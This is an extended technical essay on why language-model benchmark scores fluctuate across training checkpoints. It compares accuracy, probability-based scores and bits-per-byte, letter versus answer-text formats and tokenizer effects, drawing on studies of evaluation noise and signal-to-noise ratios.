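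Accuracy can also fall while the average margin rises, if the gains are uneven. Suppose that between checkpoints 6 and 7 the margin falls by 0.06 on the five questions that have just turned positive and rises by 0.26 on the other five. The average margin still rises to +0.20. But three of the five margins that fell had been 0.05 or less, so the model gets those questions wrong again and accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. This can happen even if the gold answer becomes more probable on all ten questions, as long as the best distractor gains slightly more on the five whose margins fell. Bits-per-byte ignores distractors, so it would then improve on every question.

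Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and if their margins are widely spread, the steps are too small to see. But the lettered format can push margins together. In a model that cannot yet bind letters to answers, the margin depends almost entirely on which letter the gold answer has, so the questions in MMLU fall into four large blocks. A slight change in the model's preference from A to D can then turn more than 3,000 right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right.

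### The error from having a limited number of questions

Another source of irregularity is that a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and estimates how far the score may lie from the model's accuracy on that whole set. For marks of 0 or 1, the formulas are:

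```
standard error = √( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions )
95% interval   = accuracy ± 1.96 × standard error
```

At 25% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.37 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either way. On 100 questions, it extends about 8.5 points, so a model that guesses at random could easily score 18% or 32%. An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions, and the interval extends 5.4 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

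The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Some reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For DROP, one such test, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points with a correction for the shared passages and 0.44 without it.

Reducing each answer to right or wrong adds to the error. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true-or-false test, and the probability it gives to the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. If each question's score is that probability, the variance of the scores is 1/12. If the score is instead 1 when the probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise, the variance rises to 1/4, and the test needs three times as many questions for the same precision.

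In a second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The cut-off then raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance about fivefold. Miller uses these examples to warn against making a model always output its most probable answer just to get steadier results, but multiple-choice accuracy also applies this cut-off.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints differ

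The interval of 0.7 points does not tell us how much two checkpoints of one model should differ by chance. Developers test all checkpoints on the same questions. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, every score on the curve is too low by a similar amount, and the differences between checkpoints hardly change. Miller's formula for the difference between two models, A and B, takes this into account:

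```
standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )
```

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. More of the error cancels when the same questions are easy for both models.

With right-or-wrong marks, only questions whose mark changes contribute to the difference. Such changes are often called flips. If *b* is the share of questions that go from wrong to right and *c* the share that go from right to wrong, the same formula becomes:

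```
difference in accuracy           = b − c
standard error of the difference = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ N )
```

Suppose that between two checkpoints, 2.5% of MMLU's questions change from wrong to right and another 2.5% change from right to wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then about ±0.4 percentage points. If the checkpoints had instead been tested on separate sets of 14,042 questions and each had scored about 37%, the interval would have been about ±1.1 points.

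Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a smooth training curve can give a false impression of precision. The curve reuses the same questions, so its ups and downs show how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the score would change with other questions. For example, two models could each give the same answers every time and score 50 and 52 out of 100. Repeating the test would always produce the same gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

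Comparing models question by question and averaging neighbouring checkpoints can make small differences much clearer. Wang shows this with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 programming tasks. One run was ahead throughout, but the difference was not statistically significant when Wang treated the two sets of results as unrelated. Comparing the runs question by question put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The gain may be smaller on a multiple-choice benchmark, because writing programs adds randomness that scoring fixed answers does not.

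#### Which questions flip

A model's answer should flip most easily when its top choices are nearly tied. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, which slightly changes its probabilities. Across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by 2 points or less, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

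Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama2-70b-chat was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and answers with a small gap changed most often when the model was compressed. Under one 4-bit compression method, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but wrong answers changed so much more often that these gains roughly cancelled the losses from right answers that changed.

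These figures come from compressing finished models, so they do not measure how many answers flip between checkpoints. But a training step also shifts the probabilities slightly, and the same near-ties should flip first. Many answers can therefore change while the accuracy curve stays flat.

Different training runs also disagree more on some questions than on others. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer varied between runs at the same checkpoint. After they adjusted for difficulty, it varied about three times as much on HellaSwag questions as on MMLU questions. They suggest this is because HellaSwag's wrong endings, chosen because they fool weak models, leave only a small gap between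 the correct answer and the closest distractor. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying only the gap.

Training a model several times to measure such noise takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues found that the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run can be used instead, because it correlates strongly with the variation between seeds across benchmarks (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match).

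### From the gold answer's probability to a mark

Flips explain why accuracy is uneven from one checkpoint to the next. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked at the longer trend. They asked at which point in the calculation a score stops following the amount of computation spent on training. Accuracy comes from the gold answer's log-likelihood in three steps:

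```
1. log-likelihood of the gold answer  →  its probability
2. its probability                    →  its share of the probability of all options
3. its share                          →  1 if it is the largest share, otherwise 0
```

The study used five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. In some families the models differed in size, while in others they were checkpoints from one training run. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute within each family, estimating compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

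On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the gold answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions in every model family examined. Converting it to a probability made no difference, because the conversion keeps the models in the same order and the main analysis used rank correlation, which depends only on order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the options lowered the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The scores had the same order of predictability in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

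The large fall at the second step comes from the distractors. Suppose the gold answer has 40% of the probability on a question with four options. If the distractors have 20% each, the model is right, but if one distractor has the remaining 60%, it is wrong. The model is always right when the gold answer's share is above 50% and always wrong when it is below 25%. Between those limits, the result depends on how the distractors split the remaining probability. Predicting accuracy on a question therefore requires predicting the probability of the strongest distractor as well as that of the gold answer.

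Schaeffer and colleagues explain that such fluctuations need not cancel over a large benchmark, because average probabilities do not determine accuracy. For example, a model might give the gold answer a probability of 0.30 on each of two questions. If the most likely distractor has 0.25 on both, the model gets both right. If it has 0.10 on one and 0.40 on the other, the average is still 0.25, but the model gets only one right.

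In most of the data that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted, the probabilities of the gold answer and the distractors rose together with compute. One reason may be that a better model is better at predicting what kind of phrase fits the question, which raises the probability of every sensible option. But the relationship was loose, and the probability of the distractors could differ by several orders of magnitude for the same gold-answer probability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each distractor of each question, but they did not test whether such trends would predict the results of larger models.

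Part of the final fall, from shares to accuracy, occurs because a mark has only two values, which limits its rank correlation with compute. If a model answers a question wrong at seven checkpoints and right at the eighth, the correlation is only 0.58, although nothing about that question is irregular. This does not affect the fall from 90% to 40%, because both of those scores are continuous. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about the effect of distractors than about the effect of the cut-off.

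It also shows that a continuous metric is not always predictable. The Brier score, which has no cut-off, followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but no more closely than the shares it is calculated from, so it did not recover what was lost at the second step. Schaeffer had argued in an earlier paper that many sudden jumps come from the choice of metric.

### Changing the format and the metric separately

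If the cut-off were the main cause of irregular curves, replacing accuracy with a probability should make lettered MMLU informative. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, provide the data to test this. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random seed for the models' starting values. They saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens and tested it on MMLU in both formats, recording accuracy and a probability.

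Madaan and colleagues describe their probability measure in one place as the probability of the correct answer and in another as that of the predicted answer. Its averages are close to 25% on benchmarks with four options and 50% on those with two, so it must be a share of the options' total probability. These averages also fit the first description better. The measure avoids the cut-off that comes from counting only the top choice, but unlike bits-per-byte, it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

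To measure how steadily a score rises, Madaan and colleagues use monotonicity, a rank correlation between the scores and the order of the checkpoints. It compares every pair of checkpoints and is 1 if the later one always scores higher, 0 if it does so half the time. They also calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the average final score divided by its standard deviation over the ten seeds. The last column of the table uses their figures but subtracts the 25% expected by chance before dividing:

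| Format and metric | Monotonicity | Average final score | Deviation between seeds | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, accuracy | 0.09 | 25.86% | 0.49 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Letters, probability | 0.15 | 25.11% | 0.07 | 348 | 1.5 |
| Answer texts, accuracy | 0.95 | 37.47% | 0.12 | 303 | about 100 |
| Answer texts, probability | 0.96 | 26.98% | 0.04 | 678 | about 50 |

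For these models, the answer format affects monotonicity far more than the metric does. Switching from letters to answer texts raises the monotonicity of accuracy from 0.09 to 0.95, while keeping the letters and switching from accuracy to probability raises monotonicity only to 0.15. When two checkpoints are compared, the later one has higher lettered accuracy about 55% of the time, higher lettered probability about 58% of the time, and higher direct-answer accuracy more than 97% of the time.

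The signal-to-noise ratio can be high even when the score doesn't change as the model learns. A test that gave every model exactly 25% would have an infinite ratio. For the lettered format, the ratio rises from 52 to 348 when probability replaces accuracy, but only because the ten runs all ended very close to 25%. After subtracting chance, the ratio is below 2 with either metric, and probability no longer has an advantage.

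The variation between seeds also fits the earlier account of flips. Averaged over all 21 checkpoints, the deviation in accuracy between seeds was 0.57 points with letters and 0.22 with answer texts. Ten runs that guessed independently would differ by about 0.37 points, so the letter scores varied more than pure guessing would produce. Different letter preferences in different runs could explain the excess. The answer-text scores varied less than their sampling error of about 0.41 points, which is expected if the runs mostly got the same questions right. Wang points out that such comparisons between seeds leave out the error from the choice of questions. The 0.22 figure is therefore useful for comparing two training runs on MMLU, but it doesn't measure how well the result would hold on new questions.

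#### After the jump

Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook the direct-answer score. The probability jumped at the same point as accuracy, so the cut-off in accuracy had not hidden a gradual rise. This is a single run, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the jump in lettered MMLU remains under the Brier score.

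As on ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B did better with letters (78.7%) than with answer texts (60.6%). The two formats still ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.92 between the scores over 70 models. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend the direct-answer format for comparing training choices early on, because it is less noisy and still seems to predict the later lettered score.

The correlation only partly supports this advice. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, and any two reasonable tests will rank the largest above the smallest. About 30 of the 70 were checkpoints from the researchers' own related models, so they were not independent cases. Even with a correlation of 0.92, the formats can rank two similar models differently, and developers usually have to compare similar models. The correlation also does not directly show that a model's early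 direct-answer score predicts its own lettered score later in training.

#### Where a continuous metric helps

On most other benchmarks, the ten 7-billion-parameter models were already above chance, and the probability often rose more steadily than accuracy. The difference was largest on COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 100 questions, where monotonicity was 0.56 for accuracy and 0.90 for the probability. On ARC-Challenge, which has more than 1,000 questions, the figures were 0.88 and 0.91, and on HellaSwag, with 10,042, both were 0.99. This is expected given the margins, because with few questions each flip changes accuracy a lot, while the probability also changes on questions that do not flip.

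Haupt and colleagues found that HellaSwag's individual questions are noisy, but flips in opposite directions largely cancel over 10,000 questions, so accuracy on the whole benchmark differed by only 0.21 points between seeds. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the benchmark with a selection of 100 questions that other researchers had proposed to save computation, the deviation rose about tenfold to 2.06 points, as one would expect with a hundredth of the questions. Monotonicity fell from 0.99 to 0.84 for accuracy but only to 0.93 for probability.

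There were two exceptions to the advantage of continuous metrics. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, monotonicity was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.29 for probability. The models scored 23.4%, where chance was 20%, so there was little progress for either metric to measure. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, monotonicity was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.30 for the continuous metric. GSM8k is not a multiple-choice test. Accuracy is based on a solution the model writes itself, while the continuous metric is the log-likelihood of a reference answer. A model can get the right number using a different method from the reference answer, which may explain why the two scores diverge.

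Qian and colleagues tested format and metric on a larger scale, with 26 models of 2 billion parameters and three models of 7 to 9 billion. Their continuous metric is the probability of the gold answer itself, without comparison to the distractors, which makes it a closer relative of bits-per-byte. They compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in one choice only. A set-up won if its scores rose more steadily, stood out more clearly from chance, or ranked the models more consistently from one checkpoint to the next. The table gives the share of comparisons that each choice won, averaged over these three criteria:

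| Choice | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Probability of the gold answer | 93% | 63% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Direct-answer format | 76% | 61% |

For small models, the direct-answer format and the continuous metric were both clearly better. For larger models, accuracy and the lettered format closed much of the gap. Accuracy rose more steadily than the alternatives in 53% of comparisons, against 9% for the small models, and the lettered format gave the more consistent ranking in 71%. The size of these changes is uncertain because only three larger models were tested and the comparison of formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian.

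Such choices can reverse a decision about which training data to use. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two set-ups. The first used answer texts and measured accuracy, while the second used answer letters and measured the probability of the correct answer. The rankings were largely opposite, and the collection that came first under one set-up came last under the other. The set-ups also differed in how they normalised and averaged the scores, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the format or the metric alone.

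## Why bits-per-byte on the correct answer moves more smoothly

Direct-answer accuracy removes the letters but still depends on the distractors and the cut-off between right and wrong. Bits-per-byte (BPB) on the gold answer depends on neither. A benchmark's BPB is the average over its *N* questions. If the gold answer to one question becomes slightly more probable, that average falls slightly, whether the answer ranks first or last among the options. The same small change affects accuracy only if the question's margin is close to zero.

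A made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that from one checkpoint to the next, the gold answer's bits per byte fall by 0.01 on average, with random variation across questions that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The distractors' bits per byte don't change, and the margins are spread evenly from −1 to +1 bits per byte. About 2.25% of the questions then go from wrong to right, and 1.75% go from right to wrong. The standard errors follow from the formulas for flips and averages.

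| | Bits-per-byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.010 | 0.5 points |
| Standard error of the change | 0.0032 | 0.63 points |
| Improvement ÷ standard error | 3.2 | 0.8 |

At this step, BPB would almost certainly improve, while accuracy would fall about one time in five. It would take about 16 times as many questions for accuracy to show the same progress as clearly. BPB's advantage would be smaller if more of the margins were near zero.

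The example keeps the probabilities of the distractors fixed. In real models they change too, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the relationship between scores and compute on ARC-Challenge disappeared once the scores took the distractors into account. These changes don't affect BPB, which is calculated only from the probability of the correct answer.

BPB is also the same kind of quantity as the training loss. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average of −log P(next token) over the training text. BPB sums the same terms over the answer's tokens and divides by the answer's length in bytes. Training therefore lowers this kind of quantity directly and improves accuracy only as a by-product. On ordinary text, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve as models and training sets grow. BPB on benchmark answers tends to do the same, but this isn't guaranteed, because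 training lowers the average loss rather than the loss on each answer, and benchmark answers are a tiny, atypical sample of text.

### Where the curve can still be rough

One question can change accuracy by at most 1/*N*, but there is no limit to how much it can change BPB. Suppose one question in a 100-question benchmark has a four-byte answer, and the model's probability for that answer drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. The question's BPB rises from 2.5 to 5.0, which raises the benchmark's average by 0.025. In the example above, that would cancel more than two checkpoints of progress. Accuracy would not change, since the model presumably got the question wrong both times. Short answers are the most sensitive to such drops because the bits are divided by fewer bytes.

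This is worse on benchmarks with few questions, because each question has more weight in the score. BPB also depends on wording, since it measures only the probability of the gold answer's exact text. If the gold answer is "iron" and a model shifts probability from "iron" to "Fe", its BPB gets worse even though it is just as likely to answer correctly. A change in the style of the training text could cause this shift on many questions at once.

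Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, provide a case in which the loss on answers was both more informative than accuracy and very noisy. They studied what happens when developers run out of text and repeat what they have. They compared ordinary ("dense") networks with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Their smallest models use about 80 million parameters per token and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, either all different or consisting of 50 million tokens repeated 32 times. The table gives averages over five random seeds:

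| Model | Times each text was seen | Loss on other held-out text | Loss on MMLU humanities | Accuracy on MMLU humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.81 | 2.13 | 24% |
| Dense | 32 | 5.48 | 3.48 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 | 4.46 | 1.91 | 25% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 32 | 6.32 | 4.36 | 25% |

The harm from repetition does not show up in accuracy. The mixture-of-experts model's loss on MMLU more than doubled, and the loss on other text confirms that repetition did harm. But none of these models could answer MMLU questions in the first place, so the rising loss means that they became worse at predicting this kind of text, not that they lost an ability to answer.

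The loss also varied considerably across the five seeds. For the mixture-of-experts model, its standard deviation was 0.92 with repeated data and 0.13 without. A difference of 2.45 is still large relative to this variation, but the smaller gap between the two repeated models, 4.36 against 3.48, is only about twice its standard error. Accuracy varied by only about one point between seeds because it was stuck at chance. Jha and colleagues do not say whether they measured the loss on letters or on answer texts, and they did not convert it to bits per byte, so these numbers are not BPB, though they show how a likelihood score can behave.

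### Thirty benchmarks with two metrics

The largest direct comparison of BPB with ordinary scores comes from Heineman and colleagues. They used 465 models and 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and they define the signal-to-noise ratio as follows:

```
signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score,
         over models that used a similar amount of training compute
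noise  = standard deviation ÷ average score,
         over the last checkpoints of a single training run
signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise
```

Unlike the ratio that Madaan and colleagues used, this one counts only the separation between different models as signal. A test on which every model got the same score would have no signal.

Heineman and colleagues then checked whether the ratio matters for two common tasks in model development. In the first, a developer trains small models on different collections of text to choose one for a large model. The study used models trained on 25 collections, which make 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the collection that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

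The second task is to predict the score of a large model from a series of smaller ones. They fitted this curve to the loss on the gold answers:

```
L(N, D) = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E
```

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are fitted constants. A second curve then predicts accuracy from loss. The target model was OLMo 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters and which Ai2 trained on 5 trillion tokens. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the actual score.

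The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither predicted it well alone. That figure is slightly inflated because Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and kept the one with the highest correlation. But the standard deviation would have done almost as well, so the result does not depend on that choice.

The table shows the effect of replacing each benchmark's usual score with BPB. The usual score is accuracy for the multiple-choice tests, the share of exactly matching answers for mathematics and quiz questions, and the share of programs that pass their tests for MBPP.

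| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score → BPB | Prediction error, usual score → BPB | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% | 9.8 → 35.9 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% | 11.8 → 14.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 2.1% | 6.6 → 44.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% → 80.0% | 0.4% → 1.9% | 5.5 → 48.0 |
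| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% | 5.5 → 41.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 47.7% → 62.3% | 5.1% → 6.6% | 1.5 → 64.8 |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% | 1.9 → 88.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% | 2.0 → 41.8 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% | 20.2 → 22.6 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% | 23.8 → 29.0 |

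The study reports that BPB improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lowered prediction error on 73%. The 90% includes two ties, ARC-Easy and AutoBencher, so decision accuracy rose on 25 of 30. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing and so score near zero on the usual metric. On MMLU, decision accuracy rose by only nine pairs out of 300 although the signal-to-noise ratio more than tripled, so noise was evidently no longer the main reason for wrong decisions there. Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints, another remedy in the study, also left MMLU's decision accuracy almost unchanged under both metrics.

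A high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy either. BoolQ has one of the highest ratios in the table under BPB, yet its decision accuracy is only 62%. Its gold answers are all "yes" or "no", and models may differ clearly and consistently in how much probability they give these two words even when they understand the questions equally well.

The ratio fell on three benchmarks: DROP, WinoGrande and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). WinoGrande is unusual because evaluators insert each option into a sentence and score the rest of the sentence, which is the same for every option. BPB then mostly measures how well a model predicts that shared ending, which may explain why it separates models less well.

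Choosing better questions can also improve decisions. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, nearly as much as from switching to BPB. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. More questions did not always help, as 1,000 randomly chosen ARC-Easy questions gave better decisions than all of MMLU.

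#### Which MMLU score BPB was up against

Heineman and colleagues report in the study's appendix that they ran multiple-choice tests in both formats because models of up to 1 billion parameters score at chance with letters. They don't say there which format the main MMLU figures come from. If the usual MMLU score in this comparison is the lettered one, the gain from BPB combines the effects of changing the metric and changing the format.

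The models were probably scored on answer texts rather than letters. Models with 150 million parameters ranked the training collections correctly in 89% of pairs, which would be next to impossible if their scores were at chance. The errors listed in the appendix imply that OLMo 2 13B scored about 51%, which is plausible for answer texts, since Llama 3 70B got 60.6% on them in the tests by Madaan and colleagues. The increase from 9.8 to 35.9 is therefore most likely due to the metric alone, and is separate from anything the models had already gained from dropping the letters.

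#### What the prediction errors measure

An error of 0.4% for BPB and one of 4.3% for accuracy can't be compared directly because they are in different units. The first means that the predicted BPB was within 0.4% of the actual BPB. Predicting the model's accuracy would require another step, from BPB to accuracy, which has its own error.

In the appendix, for example, which uses a slightly different set of fits, the prediction for MMLU missed by 0.0056 bits per byte on an actual value of about 0.75, and by 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on an actual value of about 51%. Dividing each miss by the actual score gives a percentage error, but that doesn't show how large the miss is compared with the improvement from the small models to the large one. Dividing by that improvement would be a fairer comparison.

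The same division explains part of the failures on SQuAD and Jeopardy. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so a good model can easily predict it. The appendix implies an actual BPB of only about 0.15 for SQuAD and 0.27 for Jeopardy. The prediction missed by about 0.05 bits per byte on both, which gives relative errors of 32% and 19% in this set of fits. It missed by 0.06 on CommonsenseQA, but the relative error was under 9% because the actual BPB was about 0.71. Still, a miss of 0.05 is about nine times the miss on MMLU, so the curve did fit SQuAD and Jeopardy worse than MMLU.

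### Choosing training data with small models

Decision accuracy in that study has a similar limitation. Heineman and colleagues used the same metric for the small and large models, so 92% on MMLU means that the small models' BPB correctly predicted which large model would have the lower BPB 92% of the time. But a developer usually wants to know which large model will answer more questions correctly.

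Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested that in *DataDecide*. They trained the 1,050 models that the later study reused, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The target was always the accuracy of the largest models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, scored on answer texts and averaged over the three seeds.

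Ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest ones, correctly identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of fitting curves to several model sizes did no better for the same compute. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with very small models, but HellaSwag needed much larger ones, and BoolQ was of almost no use until the models were as large as the target model.

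Magnusson and colleagues then replaced the small models' accuracy with four continuous scores, all adjusted for the length of the answers in characters:

| Score of the small model | What it averages over the questions | Do distractors lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the gold answer | No |
| Total probability | Probability of all options together | No |
| Normalised probability | Gold answer's share of that total | Yes |
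| Margin | Gold answer's probability minus that of the best distractor | Yes |

On five of the ten benchmarks, the first two scores led to better decisions than accuracy when the models were small. On the other five, all the scores did about equally well. The last two scores behaved much like accuracy throughout, although they are also continuous. So for small models, leaving out the distractors seems to have helped more than removing the cut-off, which fits the results of Schaeffer and colleagues.

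Total probability did as well as correct probability, which is more surprising because total probability rises just as much when a wrong answer becomes more probable. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it shows whether a model was trained on text about the subject of the questions. A small model that assigns fairly high probability to all four minerals after a question about Earth's core was probably trained on some geology, and a larger model trained on the same text may be able to pick the right one.

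But with more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that include distractors tended to overtake the other two, and decisions based on those two sometimes got worse. Once models can tell right answers from wrong ones, a score that ignores the wrong answers misses some of the differences between models.

The results for programming and mathematics show why the choice of target matters. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, decisions based on the accuracy of small models were hardly better than guessing, and using correct probability instead raised decision accuracy to about 80%. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, it brought no such gain unless Magnusson and colleagues also used it to score the large models, which raised decision accuracy above 80%. BPB did very well on these two benchmarks in the later study, which also used the same metric to score both small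 and large models. The failure may be due more to the target than to the metric, since models with 1 billion parameters solve very few of these problems and their ranking by accuracy is largely noise. But the 90% for Minerva MATH is not evidence that BPB can predict which model will solve more problems.

Correct probability also differs from BPB because it averages probabilities, while BPB averages their logarithms. If an answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the average probability barely changes, but the answer's log probability rises by one bit. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the probability but only about a quarter of a bit to the log probability. BPB therefore gives more weight to progress on answers that still have a low probability. This should make it well suited to weak models, but it also explains why BPB is sensitive to a few very improbable answers.

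*Olmo 3* applies these lessons in OlmoBaseEval, the collection of tests that guided development choices during training. The aim was to make decisions with small models, but these score at chance on some tasks, and the differences between them can be smaller than the noise. OlmoBaseEval therefore averages results over clusters of tasks that test similar abilities, and either adds questions to noisy tasks or drops those tasks. It uses BPB as a proxy score for small models and accuracy or pass rates for larger ones.

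That switch fits the finding that accuracy catches up as models approach the target size, but it is not independent confirmation. *Olmo 3*, DataDecide and the signal-to-noise study all come largely from Ai2, share several authors and rely on similar models, so a result that holds for the Olmo family's architecture and data might hold less well for other models.

### Models with different tokenizers

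The comparisons so far used models that split text in the same way. When tokenizers differ, loss per token is misleading. Suppose two models both give "iron" a probability of 0.10, but one encodes it as a single token and the other as "ir" and "on". The total loss on the word is 3.32 bits for both. Per token, the loss is 3.32 bits for the first model and 1.66 for the second, so the second looks twice as good even though its prediction is no better. Dividing by the word's four bytes gives 0.83 bits per byte for both.

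Many researchers have therefore called BPB independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* argues that it isn't, starting from this identity:

```
BPB = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)
```

A model that has learned nothing and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability needs log₂ *V* bits per token, where *V* is the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but needs more bits for each, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, such a model's BPB is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

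The same happens on benchmark answers. The correct answers in MMLU average 44.3 bytes. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the best size for this benchmark, the average loss is about 135 bits per answer, or 3.0 bits per byte. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about a million tokens, it is about 163 bits, or 3.7 bits per byte. Both models' accuracy is at chance.

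The head start comes from how developers build tokenizers. They usually search a large body of text for common sequences and turn each one into a single token. Common words then get a fairly high probability even from a model that picks tokens at random. If the tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of equal length, an untrained model would have no head start and would always score 8 bits per byte.

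The paper proves that, with ordinary tokenizers, no metric can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities of text get the best score, two models that make the same predictions get the same score, and all untrained models tie. BPB has the first two. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer would make all untrained models tie, but two models with identical predictions could then get different scores. The adjusted score would measure how much each model has improved from its starting point rather than how well it predicts text.

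An advantage before training may not matter much after it, so the paper also looks at trained models. Another researcher had trained the same 24-layer network on the same documents with each of 85 tokenizers. If lower BPB meant better results, the correlation between BPB and scores would be strongly negative. It was +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar, −0.22 on MBPP, −0.28 on HumanEval and −0.30 on GSM8K.

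These correlations somewhat understate the relationship, because the models differed so little that their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of one model would. But noise cannot fully explain the weak correlations, since BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. For models that differ mainly in their tokenizer, a small advantage in BPB is weak evidence of which is better at a task.

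#### The parts of an answer's cost

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* offers a reason for this that goes beyond tokenizers. The cost of a gold answer in bits splits exactly into three parts:

```
−log₂ P(gold answer text) =
    −log₂ P(the response is one of the options)            format
  + −log₂ P(it is the gold answer, given that)             decision
  + −log₂ P(it has this exact wording, given both)         rendering
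```

Accuracy depends only on the decision part, which is how the model divides its probability among the options. BPB includes all three parts. The rendering part is zero when each option has only one wording, as in a multiple-choice test, but it matters for mathematics and programming, where many different solutions are correct and BPB measures the probability of just one.

In the earlier example about Earth's core, the four options together had a probability of 0.21 at the first checkpoint and 0.27 at the third. The cost of "iron" divides as follows:

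| Checkpoint | Format | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 bits | 1.07 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 3 | 1.89 bits | 0.75 bits | 2.64 bits |

Slightly more than half of the improvement comes from the format part, even though only the gold answer became more probable. If the probability of all four options had doubled instead, iron's BPB would have fallen by 0.25, but the decision part and accuracy without length normalisation would not have changed.

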